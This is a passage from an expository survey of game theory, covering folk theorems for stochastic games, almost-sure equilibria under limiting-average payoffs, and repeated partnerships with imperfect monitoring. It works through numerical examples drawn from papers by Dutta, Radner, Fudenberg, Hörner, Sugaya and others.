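The punishment must be an equilibrium too, and in a stochastic game, repeating an equilibrium of each stage game may not be one. Here, a player who cooperates once while the other defects loses 1 now and raises the probability of the high state from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of only 0.3δ, so permanent defection is an equilibrium for every δ. If the states' payoffs differed by 4 instead of 1, the gain would be 1.2δ, and permanent defection would not be an equilibrium for δ above 5/6.

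We can turn the example into a repeated game. The high state adds 1 to every payoff, so we add to the payoffs from each pair of actions the expected bonus that pair creates for the next stage. For very patient players, mutual cooperation is then worth 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 each and mutual defection 0.2 each, while a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator −0.5. The feasible long-run payoffs are all mixtures of these four payoff pairs, and each player's minmax level is 0.2.

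### Dutta's folk theorem

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to stochastic games whose long-run possibilities do not depend on where they start. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, states Dutta's three assumptions as follows:

- The set of feasible long-run average payoffs, including those that require a public lottery, is the same from every first state.
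- Each player's long-run minmax level is the same from every first state.
- The feasible set has full dimension, meaning as many dimensions as there are players.

Under these assumptions, patient players can sustain every feasible payoff vector that gives each of them more than the minmax level, whatever the starting state. In the example, these are all the mixtures of the four outcomes above that give each player more than 0.2.

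The first assumption holds if the players can jointly move the game from any state to any other. If they start in a bad state, they can leave it, and the weight on the periods before they do goes to zero as δ approaches one. The minmax level needs a different argument, because the player being punished will not help the others move the state. Both assumptions hold if the game is irreducible, meaning that no player can prevent the others from making every state reachable from every other. The example is irreducible because every pair of actions can lead to either state.

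Games that can end in either 1∗ or 0∗, such as the Big Match, do not satisfy these conditions.

Full dimension makes it possible to punish one player without punishing the others equally. Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example that lacks it, a repeated game in which three players each choose one of two actions. All three receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. But whatever mixed actions the players use, at least two of them choose the same action with probability at least 1/2 each, so the third can choose it too and receive at least 1/4. If m is the lowest subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff, then m ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δm, so m is at least 1/4 at every discount factor. Payoffs between 0 and 1/4 are feasible and above the minmax level, but the players cannot sustain them, because any punishment harms the punishers just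 as much.

### How the proof works

The first step of the proof is to find play that produces the target payoffs. An extreme point of the feasible set maximises some weighted sum of the players' payoffs. Maximising that sum is a one-player problem, so by Blackwell's theorem a pure stationary profile attains the point. The average payoff under such a profile converges almost surely, by the ergodic theorem for finite Markov chains. If the chain has a single recurrent class, the limit is the same from every starting state.

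In the example, suppose player 1 defects only in the low state and player 2 always cooperates. The chain then spends 5/6 of its time in the high state, and the average payoffs converge to 3 for player 1 and 7/3 for player 2.

Other targets are mixtures of such payoffs. For example, (3.1, 1.77) puts weight 2/3 on mutual cooperation and 1/3 on defection by player 1 alone. The players can cooperate for two stages out of every three and have only player 1 defect in the third, which keeps each player's expected payoff from any stage onwards close to the target. A single lottery before the game would not work, because it might choose defection by player 1 alone for ever. Player 2 would then get −0.5 at every stage, but could secure 0.2 by defecting permanently.

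Next, the strategies in the proof must deter deviations. Permanent defection is enough in the example because it is an equilibrium, but in most games punishing someone lowers the punishers' own payoffs. *Stochastic games with hidden states* (Yamamoto, 2019) describes how Dutta adapts Fudenberg and Maskin's solution. If player i deviates, the others hold i to the minmax level for T stages. Afterwards everyone plays towards a new target wⁱ, which gives each punisher more than they would have received after deviating themselves. Full dimension guarantees that such targets exist.

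To see how long the punishment must last, suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A deviation gains at most 1 at the current stage. It may also move the game to a better state, which adds at most a fixed amount C to the player's total payoff. If the player would otherwise receive w per stage and has minmax level m, T stages of punishment reduce that total by about T(w − m). The players therefore choose T greater than (1 + C)/(w − m), using the smallest w − m that any player has on the path or under the later targets.

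The minmax strategy is designed for a game that never ends, but it still keeps the deviator's payoff low if it is stopped after a large number of stages T. This also depends on ergodicity. With finitely many observed states, the minmax strategy makes the influence of the first state fade, so for large T the deviator's average payoff over T stages is close to the long-run minmax level.

Only after fixing T do we let δ approach one. The punishers may receive as little as 0 for T stages, and the new target must compensate them. Suppose it gives a punisher 0.1 more per stage than that player would get after refusing to punish. If the punishment, including the stage of the refusal, takes 101 stages, it is enough that

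0.1δ^101 ≥ 1 − δ^101,

which holds for δ above about 0.9991. At δ = 0.9 the left-hand side is about 0.000002, so a reward after the punishment would have almost no effect. Choosing δ first and then making T large would therefore break the proof. A δ near one also makes the differences between first states negligible.

### Long games with a last stage

The proof relies on punishing deviations in later stages, so it does not automatically extend to games with a long but finite horizon. Marlats gives a two-state game that satisfies all of Dutta's assumptions. The main state has the following payoffs.

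| | D | G | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 2.5 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **H** | 6, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 2.5 |

The action pair (M, K) moves the game to a second state for one stage, where both players receive −5 or less. Every other pair keeps the game in the main state. In the discounted game, the players can sustain (B, D) forever by switching permanently to (H, G) after any deviation. Player 1 can gain 2 by choosing H once but then loses 1 at every later stage, so δ ≥ 2/3 is enough to deter player 1. For player 2, δ ≥ 1/2 is enough.

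This plan fails if the players know which stage is last. At the last stage, an equilibrium can use only H, M, G and K. Marlats shows by induction that the players must then choose (H, G) at every earlier stage, so the average payoffs tend to (3, 2) instead of (4, 2.5). But no deviation from the trigger profile gains more than 2 in total. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium of every long enough game, and (4, 2.5) is a uniform equilibrium payoff. Long horizons and patient discounting give different results here because exact equilibrium is required.

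Changing states can also help when the horizon is finite. In another of Marlats's games, the stage game is a prisoner's dilemma in each of three states, but the payoff from mutual defection is 2, 1 or −2 depending on the state. The players can cooperate until a fixed number of stages before the end. If nobody has deviated, they finish by defecting in the state where that payoff is 2. After a deviation, they move to the state where it is only 1 and defect there until the end.

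### Noisy public signals

Dutta's theorem covers games in which players see each other's actions. Two papers independently extended it to games in which players see only the state and a noisy public signal of the actions: *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) and *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009). Both appeared in journals in 2011. They study perfect public equilibria, in which strategies depend only on past states and signals and form an equilibrium after every public history.

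In a repeated game, one can split a player's payoff into today's payoff and an equilibrium payoff from tomorrow on. With several states, tomorrow's set of equilibrium payoffs may differ from today's. Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore divide the game at the moment when it returns to its current state. If τ stages pass before the return, the payoff is

v = E[ (1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + … + δ^(τ−1)g₍τ₎) + δ^τ w ],

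where w is an equilibrium payoff from the same state and depends on the signals seen in the meantime. Until the return, the players' actions depend only on the current state. All rewards and punishments come later, through w.

Irreducibility limits how long players must wait for the game to return to a given state. In the two-state example, the next state is high with probability at least 0.2 and low with probability at least 0.1, whatever the players do. The expected return time is therefore at most 5 stages for the high state and 10 for the low state. At δ = 0.999, the next ten stages have only about 1% of the total weight in the discounted payoff.

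The signals must carry enough information for w to provide the right incentives. Individual full rank requires that a player's actions produce linearly independent distributions of signals. Pairwise full rank requires that the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's, so that w can transfer payoff from the likely deviator to the other player. If the players in the two-state example saw only the state, pairwise full rank would fail because it needs at least three possible signals and there are only two states. After a low state, the players could infer that someone had probably defected but not who, and punishing both would lower their total payoff.

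Hörner and colleagues allow the next state to serve as a signal, so their rank conditions are weaker. In one of their examples, player 1 acts only in state 1 and player 2 only in state 2. The active player can choose L, which gives both players 1, or R, which gives the active player 0 and the other 3. The other player doesn't see the choice, but becomes active with probability 0.9 after L and 0.1 after R.

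If both players always choose R, each averages 3/2. Patient players can sustain this payoff even though L pays the active player more now and gives a better chance of leaving the bad position. This works because a change of state is evidence that the active player chose L, and the players can respond to it. If both actions led to the same transition probabilities, no one could detect L, and (1, 1) would be the only equilibrium payoff.

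### Computing the limit without a discount factor

Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011) also give an algorithm for computing the limit of the equilibrium payoffs as δ approaches one. According to their published abstract, it applies even where the folk theorem fails, provided the limit does not depend on the first state.

The algorithm takes a vector λ of weights on the players' payoffs (here λ is not the discount rate) and looks for the largest possible weighted sum λ·v. Besides the payoff vector v, it chooses adjustments x, which add an amount to each player's stage payoff depending on the current state, the next state and the signal. There are two conditions:

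- In every state, some Nash equilibrium of the one-stage game with adjusted payoffs pays exactly v.
- Whenever the game goes through several different states and returns to the first of them, the adjustments along the way have a weighted sum of at most zero, whatever the signals. The same holds when the game stays in one state.

Let k(λ) be the supremum of the weighted sums. The weights λ rule out every payoff vector v with λ·v > k(λ), and H is the set of payoff vectors that no weights rule out. If H has a non-empty interior and the first state does not matter in the limit, the equilibrium payoff sets converge to H.

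In the two-state example with visible actions, we put a weight of 1/2 on each player. We add 1 to both payoffs when the state goes from low to high, subtract 1 when it goes from high to low, and add nothing otherwise. Under mutual cooperation, the adjusted payoff is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 in the high state and 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 in the low state. A player who defects alone would get 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 in the high state and also 3.5 in the low state. A transfer of 0.6 from the defector to the other player removes the gain without changing the weighted sum. The adjustments cancel over every round trip, and no other behaviour has a higher average total, so k(λ) = 2.9.

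With a single state, the second condition requires every adjustment to have a weighted sum of at most zero. Fudenberg and Levine had already found that algorithm for repeated games. The single-state requirement would be too strict here, since moving from low to high makes both players better off.

The discount factor drops out because an adjustment x changes the payoff from the next stage on by x(1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.99, the 0.6 transfer lowers the defector's later payoff by only 0.006 per stage. As δ approaches one, these changes become small enough to stay within the set of equilibrium payoffs. This has to be proved over long blocks of stages, because a single move to a better state can move the later payoff in the wrong direction.

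If the rank conditions hold and the first state does not matter, H is the full set of feasible payoffs at or above the minmax levels. H can be smaller when some players live for only one stage. In a political example by Hörner and colleagues, these short-lived players are households that decide whether to produce, while the party in power secretly either collects a fixed tax or confiscates everything. Suppose the tax is half of output, producing costs a quarter of output, and a party stays in power with probability 0.9 after taxing and 0.1 after confiscating. The highest average payoff a party could get while households respond optimally is about 0.48, but no equilibrium gives it more than about 0.44 in the limit.

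### When the state changes slowly

A discount factor can be close to one because players care a lot about the distant future, or because they move very often. If a stage lasts Δ units of time and the interest rate is r, then δ = e^(−rΔ), which tends to one if r or Δ tends to zero. The cause makes no difference in a repeated game, but it does in a stochastic game, because the state may still change at the same speed in calendar time when the stages become shorter.

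Pęski and Wiseman (2015) study this second limit in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*. The probability of leaving the current state in one stage is (1 − δ)γ, where the rate γ may depend on the actions. If γ is constant, the expected discounted weight before the first change of state is 1/(1 + δγ), which does not vanish as δ approaches one.

Suppose that in the two-state example, under mutual cooperation, the state falls from high to low with probability 0.1(1 − δ) and rises from low to high with probability 0.9(1 − δ). The chain still spends 90% of its time in the high state, so the average payoff almost surely converges to 2.9 for every δ. But the discounted payoffs are

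- from the high state: 3 − 0.1δ/(1 + δ), which tends to 2.95
- from the low state: 2 + 0.9δ/(1 + δ), which tends to 2.45.

For each fixed δ the chain forgets its first state, but it takes longer to do so as δ approaches one.

The set of equilibrium payoffs therefore usually depends on the first state, even in the limit. Pęski and Wiseman assign a set of payoff vectors to each state. Players must be able to generate every vector in a state's set by acting in that state and then, when the state changes, moving to a vector in the new state's set. Each vector must also give every player at least the minmax level, calculated with the same restriction on what follows a change of state. Limits of equilibrium payoffs always belong to the largest collection of sets that meets these conditions. In almost all finite-state games where the sets have full dimension and the signals are informative enough,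 the equilibrium payoffs fill this collection in the limit.

The ordinary minmax level is not enough here because it allows the punishers to do anything forever. When the state changes slowly, much of the punishment may take place in later states, where the punishers must also be willing to carry it out. But the approach does not need irreducibility, so it covers, for example, a race in which the first firm to make a breakthrough captures the market permanently. In Pęski and Wiseman (2014), *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes*, the state instead changes often but in small steps, as when each day's catch slightly reduces a fish stock, and the initial state still matters in the limit.

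### Equilibrium on almost every play

All these results compare expected payoffs. If the players care only about the long-run average, one can impose the stronger requirement that a deviation has zero probability of giving the deviator a higher average. Borkar and Ghosh (1993), in *Denumerable State Stochastic Games with Limiting Average Payoff*, call a strategy profile that meets this requirement an almost-sure equilibrium. They note that in many applications people experience only one realisation of the process, so the expected value may not be what matters to them.

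The requirement is stronger than equilibrium in expectation. Suppose a player can stay in a state that pays 0.6 at every stage, or leave for an absorbing state that pays 1 or 0 forever, with probability 1/2 each. Staying has the higher expected average, 0.6 instead of 0.5. But leaving gives a higher average with probability 1/2, so staying is not optimal in the almost-sure sense.

In the two-state example, no such gamble exists against an opponent who always defects. Let V be 1 in the high state and 0 in the low state. At every stage, whatever a player does, the expected payoff plus the expected value of V at the next stage is at most 0.2 plus the current value of V. Defecting gives equality and cooperating gives less. Adding these inequalities over n stages cancels V except at the two ends, which gives

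ḡ₍n₎ ≤ 0.2 + (V(z₁) − V(z₍n+1₎))/n + (e₁ + … + e₍n₎)/n,

where e₍t₎ is the difference between what happens at stage t and its conditional expectation. The second term on the right is at most 1/n. By the martingale law of large numbers, the last term almost surely tends to zero. So even a deviation that depends on the whole history almost surely has an upper long-run average of at most 0.2, and permanent defection is an almost-sure equilibrium.

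Stationary strategies can also sustain a good deal of cooperation here. If both players always cooperate in the high state and cooperate with probability (√17 − 3)/2, about 0.56, in the low state, each averages about 2.72. The same argument, with 2.72 in place of 0.2 and V = 2.81 in the high state, shows that, almost surely, no deviation does better. The state acts as a noisy record of past behaviour because defection makes the low state more likely, and the opponent cooperates less in that state.

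Borkar and Ghosh prove that an almost-sure equilibrium in stationary strategies exists for any finite number of players in a class of games with countably many states, bounded continuous payoffs and compact action sets. With infinitely many states, the game could drift away for ever and its averages might never settle. They therefore impose three conditions:

- Under every stationary profile, the chain can reach every state from every other.
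- From each state, only finitely many next states are possible, whatever the players do.
- There is a function w of the state, tending to infinity, that falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 in expectation at every stage spent outside a finite set of states, whatever the strategies. Very large jumps of w must also be rare, with an exponential bound on their probability.

The third is a Liapunov condition. For example, suppose the state is the number of jobs waiting in a queue, and w equals that number. If the probability of an arrival is always at most 0.4, and the probability of finishing a job is at least 0.5 whenever the queue is not empty, then w falls by at least 0.1 per stage on average until the queue empties. A queue of 50 jobs therefore empties in at most 500 stages on average. A process that always moves from state n to state n + 1 violates the condition.

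Under these conditions, the average payoff from any stationary profile converges almost surely to a constant that does not depend on the starting state. Now suppose one player deviates, possibly to a non-stationary strategy, while the others keep to stationary strategies. Borkar and Ghosh record how often each combination of state and actions occurs. Under the Liapunov condition, these frequencies almost surely do not escape to ever more distant states. Borkar and Ghosh also show that the deviator could have produced any limit of the frequencies with a stationary strategy. So almost surely no deviation does better in the long run than the best stationary one.

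A fixed-point theorem then gives a stationary profile in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. For bounded payoffs, the almost-sure statement implies the usual statement about expected averages. In the two-player zero-sum case, the game therefore has a value and both players have stationary optimal strategies. This result does not cover the Big Match, where player 1 has no optimal strategy, because the game's absorbing states violate the first condition.

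## A partnership with noisy results: efficient without discounting, wasteful with it

Patient players who see only noisy signals can still sustain efficient payoffs if the signals contain enough information about who deviated. In a partnership, the players see only a joint result that depends on everyone's effort, which often does not contain enough. In that case, partners who care only about the long-run average can still be fully efficient, but partners who discount lose a fixed amount per stage, however patient they are.

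Suppose two partners each decide at every stage whether to work or shirk. The result is good with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.6 if only one works and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner receives 7 from a good result and −3 from a bad one, and working costs 4. The expected stage payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Work | Shirk |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Shirk** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

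The partners see the result but not each other's effort. Each partner's payoff depends only on the result and their own effort, so they learn nothing more from it. Shirking always gains a partner 1 at the current stage, and each partner's minmax level is 0. If the partners could see each other's effort, the trigger rule would sustain (2, 2) for every δ of at least 1/3.

### Telling accidents from deliberate offences

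Rubinstein (1979) studied a problem in which only one side's behaviour is hidden in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident*. For example, society sees that someone has failed to declare income, but not whether they did so on purpose. An honest person still commits the offence by accident with probability α at each stage. In a single encounter, leniency encourages deliberate offences, so society may have to punish accidental ones too.

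When the encounter repeats forever, society can look at the person's record. Rubinstein's rule punishes an offence at stage t + 1 only if the share of earlier stages with an offence exceeds

α + √(2kα(1 − α) · ln ln t / t), for some k > 1.

By the law of the iterated logarithm, an honest person's share of accidents almost surely exceeds this limit at only finitely many stages, so they are wrongly punished only finitely often. With α = 0.1 and k = 1.5, the limit is 16.4% after 100 stages, 12.3% after 1,000 and 10.8% after 10,000. If someone also offends deliberately at 3% of stages, their long-run share of accidents and offences combined is 12.7%, which is over the limit from around stage 700.

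The tolerance has to shrink to zero, but not too fast. With a constant tolerance of ε, a person could deliberately offend in a fraction ε/2 of stages and almost surely be punished only finitely many times. With no tolerance, or with k below 1, even an honest person would almost surely be punished infinitely many times. Any tolerance that shrinks to zero more slowly than Rubinstein's also works, and some have a simpler proof. If the tolerance is t^(−1/4), Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an honest record is over the limit at stage t by e^(−2√t). These bounds have a finite sum, so an honest record is almost surely over the limit at only finitely many stages.

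Offenders cannot gain under Rubinstein's payoffs, which are 4 for an unpunished offence, 3 for no offence and at most 2 for a punished one. If a person's average is above 3 + α plus the current tolerance, the share of offences must be above the limit. Society then punishes any offence at the next stage, so the next payoff is at most 3 and the average falls by at least α/(t + 1). These reductions would add up to infinity if the average stayed that high, so it has to come back down. On every play, the offender's upper long-run average is therefore at most 3 + α, which an honest person almost surely receives. This makes honesty a best reply in the almost-sure sense that Borkar and Ghosh use.

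### Reviews between two partners

In a partnership, neither side sees the other's effort, and the partners can punish only by shirking, which makes bad results more likely. If results during a punishment counted in the record, one punishment could trigger the next. The partners can avoid this by starting a new record after each punishment.

For example, the partners can hold a series of reviews, with the k-th review lasting k stages. Both work during a review. If it produces at most 0.1k + k^(3/4) bad results, the next review starts immediately. Otherwise, both shirk for k stages before the next review starts.

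If both partners follow the rule, the probability of failing the k-th review is at most e^(−2√k). With probability one, they fail only finitely many reviews, and each partner's average payoff converges to 2.

**If one partner deviates,** each stage of shirking during a review gains 1 and adds 0.3 to the expected number of bad results. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for martingales. So almost surely, in all but finitely many reviews, a partner who shirks at s stages produces at least 0.1k + 0.3s − k^(3/4) bad results. To pass, s can be at most 2k^(3/4)/0.3, which is a vanishing share of the k stages. A partner who fails gets at most 3 per stage in the review and at most 0 in the equally long punishment, or 1.5 on average. The deviator's upper long-run average is therefore almost surely at most 2. (These are expected stage payoffs, but by the martingale law of large numbers realised payoffs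 have the same long-run average.)

So (2, 2) is an equilibrium payoff without discounting. In *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, Radner (1986) proved for partnerships more generally that Nash equilibria can sustain efficient actions if players care about the long-run average of their expected stage payoffs. In the example, the bounds on a partner's gain from deviating do not depend on the deviation, so the review strategies also make (2, 2) a uniform equilibrium payoff.

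However, the strategies are not an exact equilibrium for a player who discounts. A review of 10,000 stages allows 2,000 bad results, but honest partners expect only 1,000, so one partner can shirk at 3,000 stages with little risk of failing the review. The gains from shirking have positive value at every δ below one, although they do not affect the long-run average because their share of total payoffs shrinks toward zero as reviews get longer.

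### The cost of deterring each deviation

In an exact equilibrium, the partners have to deter every single act of shirking. Let u be each partner's payoff when both work and g the gain from shirking. Let p be the probability of a good result when both work, and q the probability when one shirks. Consider equilibria that treat the partners alike and depend only on past results, and let v be the highest payoff they can give. If a partner's payoff from the next stage on is x after a good result and y after a bad one, then

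v = (1 − δ)u + δ[px + (1 − p)y].

Shirking gains (1 − δ)g now but lowers the probability of a good result by p − q. To deter it, the players need

δ(p − q)(x − y) ≥ (1 − δ)g.

Since x is itself an equilibrium payoff, it cannot exceed v. Replacing x by v and using the smallest gap x − y that deters shirking gives

v ≤ (1 − δ)u + δv − (1 − δ)(1 − p)g/(p − q).

After collecting the terms in v, we can divide by 1 − δ, and the discount factor disappears:

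v ≤ u − g(1 − p)/(p − q).

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce gave this formula in 1991. In the example, it limits each partner's payoff to 2 − 0.1/0.3, or about 1.67. A bad result has to reduce each partner's total future payoff by 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33. Bad results occur at 10% of stages even when nobody shirks, so the expected loss is 0.33 per stage. A more patient player needs a smaller reduction per later stage, but the reduction affects more stages.

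Treating the partners differently does not help. By the same calculation, the sum of their payoffs is at most 3.33, because a bad result has to hurt both of them. Randomising between working and shirking does not help here either if strategies depend only on past results.

### Two ways to reach the bound

The partners can reach 1.67 by holding a public lottery after each bad result. With probability 2(1 − δ)/δ they shirk for ever, and otherwise they continue to work. This is possible for every δ of at least 2/3. At δ = 0.99 the probability is about 2%, so cooperation lasts 495 stages on average. The discounted payoff is 1.67 at every such δ, because five sixths of the discounted weight falls before cooperation ends. But cooperation almost surely ends eventually, so the long-run average payoff is 0. As in the Big Match, the average time until this happens grows in proportion to the player's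 horizon.

The partners can also punish briefly and forgive. After a bad result, both shirk for two stages, and a lottery decides whether to add a third, which it must do in about 3% of punishments at δ = 0.99. The discounted payoff is again 1.67, but the average payoff now almost surely converges to about 1.66. Two equilibria can therefore have the same discounted payoff at every high δ but very different long-run averages.

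If the partners always shirk for exactly three stages after a bad result, their strategies are an equilibrium for every δ above about 0.81, so they do not need to know its exact value. Their payoff tends to 2/1.3, about 1.54, as δ approaches one. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) calls a profile a Blackwell equilibrium if it is an equilibrium for all high enough discount factors. The bound of 1.67 also applies to such profiles, and the partners can get as close to it as they like by shirking for the third stage only with a small fixed probability.

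The requirement matters more when players benefit from randomising. Cavounidis and colleagues study the same payoffs when the probability of a good result is 0.9 if both work, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. If both always work until they punish, the formula gives at most 1. But one partner's shirking is much easier to detect when the other also shirks. If each shirks about 5% of the time, the best symmetric payoff rises to about 1.04 in the limit.

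However, a partner will randomise only if exactly indifferent between working and shirking. Shirking yields 1 more now, so later payoffs must exactly offset that gain, and the amount required depends on δ. Cavounidis and colleagues show that, without a public lottery, Blackwell equilibria with noisy public signals can generally use only pure action profiles and equilibria of the stage game.

### Why hiding results can help

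Reviews reduce waste because they use many results to judge many decisions at once. Partners who discount future payoffs could do the same if they did not see the results immediately. Suppose they learn the results of three stages together and punish only if all three are bad. This happens with probability 0.001 if neither partner shirks and 0.004 if one partner shirks once. The expected loss from deterring shirking is about the same for all three stages together as it previously was for one, so the loss per stage is a third as large. Each partner gets about 1.89 instead of 1.67.

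Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed that delaying information can help in this way. But punishments then have to be much harsher, because they occur so rarely. With blocks of three stages, δ has to be above about 0.994 even if the punishment is to shirk for ever. The delay is also essential, because if the partners saw a good result at the first stage of a block, they could shirk at the next two without risk.

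### When the waste takes the form of too much effort

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) gives the original example of a fixed loss. Each partner i chooses an effort aᵢ ≥ 0, and the project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, capped at 1. Each partner gets 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus c·aᵢ² for effort. With c = 2.8, the symmetric outcomes include the following:

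| | Effort of each partner | Payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a single stage | 0.179 | 0.268 |
| Best repeated-game equilibrium with discounting | 0.5 | 0.300 |
| Efficient outcome | 0.357 | 0.357 |

At the efficient effort, the project fails 29% of the time, so the partners would have to punish often. If we repeat the calculation above with effort a at each stage, where a lies between the single-stage equilibrium effort and 1/2, the payoff after punishments is at most 3ca² − 2ca + 1. At the efficient effort this bound is only 0.071, which is less than the partners would get by never cooperating. The expression is convex in a, so it is largest at one end of the range, which is a = 1/2 when c = 2.8.

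If each partner exerts effort 1/2, the project always succeeds, so a failure means that someone deviated. The partners can respond by returning to the single-stage equilibrium forever. This threat is enough to deter deviation when δ is above about 0.982. The partners never have to carry it out, because they work harder than is efficient.

Radner and colleagues prove that for c between 2 + √(5/8) ≈ 2.79 and 3, the average of the two partners' payoffs is at most 1 − c/4 in every equilibrium, for every δ below one. This bound rules out even unequal efficient outcomes. At c = 2.8 the bound is 0.300, and even the most unequal efficient split that leaves neither partner with a negative payoff averages 0.301. Without discounting, equilibria can attain every efficient payoff vector that gives both partners more than the single-stage equilibrium. The set of equilibrium payoffs therefore jumps at δ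 = 1. Fudenberg and Maskin contrast this with two-player games in which players see each other's actions, where their folk theorem rules out such a jump.

### Results that identify the deviator

If the results indicate which partner probably deviated, partners who discount future payoffs can shift payoff from that partner to the other, as in the stochastic games with noisy public signals.

Suppose there are two kinds of bad result, a delay and a fault. If both partners work, the probabilities are 0.9 for a good result and 0.05 for each kind of bad one. If partner 1 shirks, they change to 0.6 for a good result, 0.3 for a delay and 0.1 for a fault. If partner 2 shirks, the probabilities of a delay and a fault are swapped. Now let partner 1 transfer a total future payoff of 5 to partner 2 after a delay, and let partner 2 transfer the same amount to partner 1 after a fault. When both work, the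 expected transfers cancel. A partner who shirks gains 1 now but gives up, on average, a net future payoff of (0.3 − 0.1) · 5 = 1, so there is no gain from shirking. The transfers don't reduce the partners' combined payoff.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) turned this idea into a general result in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. Their central condition requires action profiles at which, for any two players, no deviation by one leads to the same distribution of results as a deviation by the other. Under this and the theorem's other conditions, patient players can get arbitrarily close to efficiency.

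With only good and bad results, the partnership fails the condition because shirking by either partner lowers the probability of a good result to 0.6. It would still fail if the partners were unequal. For example, if shirking by partner 2 lowered the probability to 0.5, partner 2 could bring it to 0.6 by shirking three quarters of the time.

The main step in the proof is a lemma about transfers, meaning future rewards and punishments. Suppose some transfers make a pure action profile optimal for every player, and any two players' deviations can be told apart. Then, for any weights that are non-zero for at least two players, there are also transfers with a constant weighted sum that make the profile optimal. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin report in *Erratum* that Songzi Du found a mistake in their original proof, and they give a correct one.

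If only one player's actions are hidden, as when an employer pays a worker, the difficulty largely disappears. Radner and colleagues explain that the players can reward the worker by transferring payoff from the employer, whose behaviour they can check directly. If both players' actions are hidden and the results do not distinguish one player's deviations from the other's, both must sometimes be rewarded at the same time. The target payoffs must therefore lie below the efficient frontier to leave room for these joint rewards.

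### How quickly payoffs approach efficiency

Even when results identify the deviator, discounted equilibrium payoffs approach (2, 2) slowly. Hörner and Takahashi (2016), in *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, study the prisoner's dilemma above, where every public signal has positive probability whatever the players do. They prove that the distance from (2, 2) to the nearest perfect public equilibrium payoff is at least a constant times √(1 − δ). Under the usual rank conditions, patient players can achieve this rate.

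The square root comes from the shape of the set of equilibrium payoffs. Let d be the distance from (2, 2) to the nearest equilibrium payoff. Near that point, the edge of the set curves with a radius of about d. Providing incentives moves later payoffs sideways by about 1 − δ, which lowers the weighted sum of payoffs by about (1 − δ)²/d because of the curve. The partners can make up for this loss only because today's payoff of (2, 2) is better than their overall payoff, a gain of about (1 − δ)d. So (1 − δ)d must be at least of order (1 − δ)²/d, which means that d is at least of order √(1 − δ).

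Convergence can be slower for payoffs at the minmax level, because punishing a player may lower the other players' payoffs. Hörner and Takahashi find rates of convergence when the folk theorem holds.

| What players see | Payoffs above every minmax level | Whole set of feasible payoffs at or above the minmax levels |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | exact once δ is high enough | (1 − δ)^(1/2) at worst, but at least as fast as 1 − δ in almost all games |
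| Noisy public signals | (1 − δ)^(1/2) under mild conditions | (1 − δ)^(1/4) at worst, (1 − δ)^(1/3) in the prisoner's dilemma |

At δ = 0.98, the square root of 1 − δ is about 14%, the cube root 27% and the fourth root 38%. The actual distance is one of these numbers times a constant that depends on the game.

Private strategies, which also depend on a player's own past actions that the others cannot see, can raise payoffs at a given δ. But *Rate of Convergence in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that they cannot make payoffs approach efficiency at an essentially faster rate than the square root. The result covers all Nash equilibria with finitely many signals, public or private, if every signal has positive probability after every action profile. If payoffs are very close to (2, 2), the partners must work almost all the time, even after the most suspicious results. Later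 play then depends very little on the signals, and only extremely patient players would respond to such small differences.

### Better signals or more patience

More informative signals can partly replace patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in every Nash equilibrium each player's gain from a deviation satisfies

gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) · detectability · payoff variance ).

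Each term is the usual discounted average over the whole game. Payoff variance measures how much the player's stage payoff varies between the action profiles in use. Detectability is a sum over the signals, where each signal contributes the squared change in its probability caused by the deviation, divided by its original probability. In the partnership with two results, shirking when both should work has detectability 0.3²/0.9 + 0.3²/0.1 = 1.

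Suppose the partners spend a share f of the discounted weight on mutual shirking and work the rest of the time. Their payoff variance is then 4f(1 − f), and the inequality requires f to be at least (1 − δ)/(4δ). At δ = 0.99 this minimum is about 0.25%, whereas the equilibrium that pays 1.67 needs a share of one sixth. One reason for the difference is that the inequality holds however the same information is distributed, even if only a neutral mediator sees the results and tells the partners what to do. Partners can gain a lot from not seeing results immediately, as the blocks of three stages showed.

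The inequality also shows how patience can make up for poor signals. If shirking lowered the probability of a good result from 0.9 to 0.87 instead of 0.6, detectability would be 0.01, and the discount rate would have to be about 100 times smaller for the inequality to allow as much cooperation. If detectability is very small compared with 1 − δ, play has to be close to a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, in which a mediator may coordinate the players' choices. If detectability is very large compared with 1 − δ, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for public signals that contain separate, independent information about each player's action. Patient players can then sustain payoffs that are better for everyone than those of a stage-game equilibrium.

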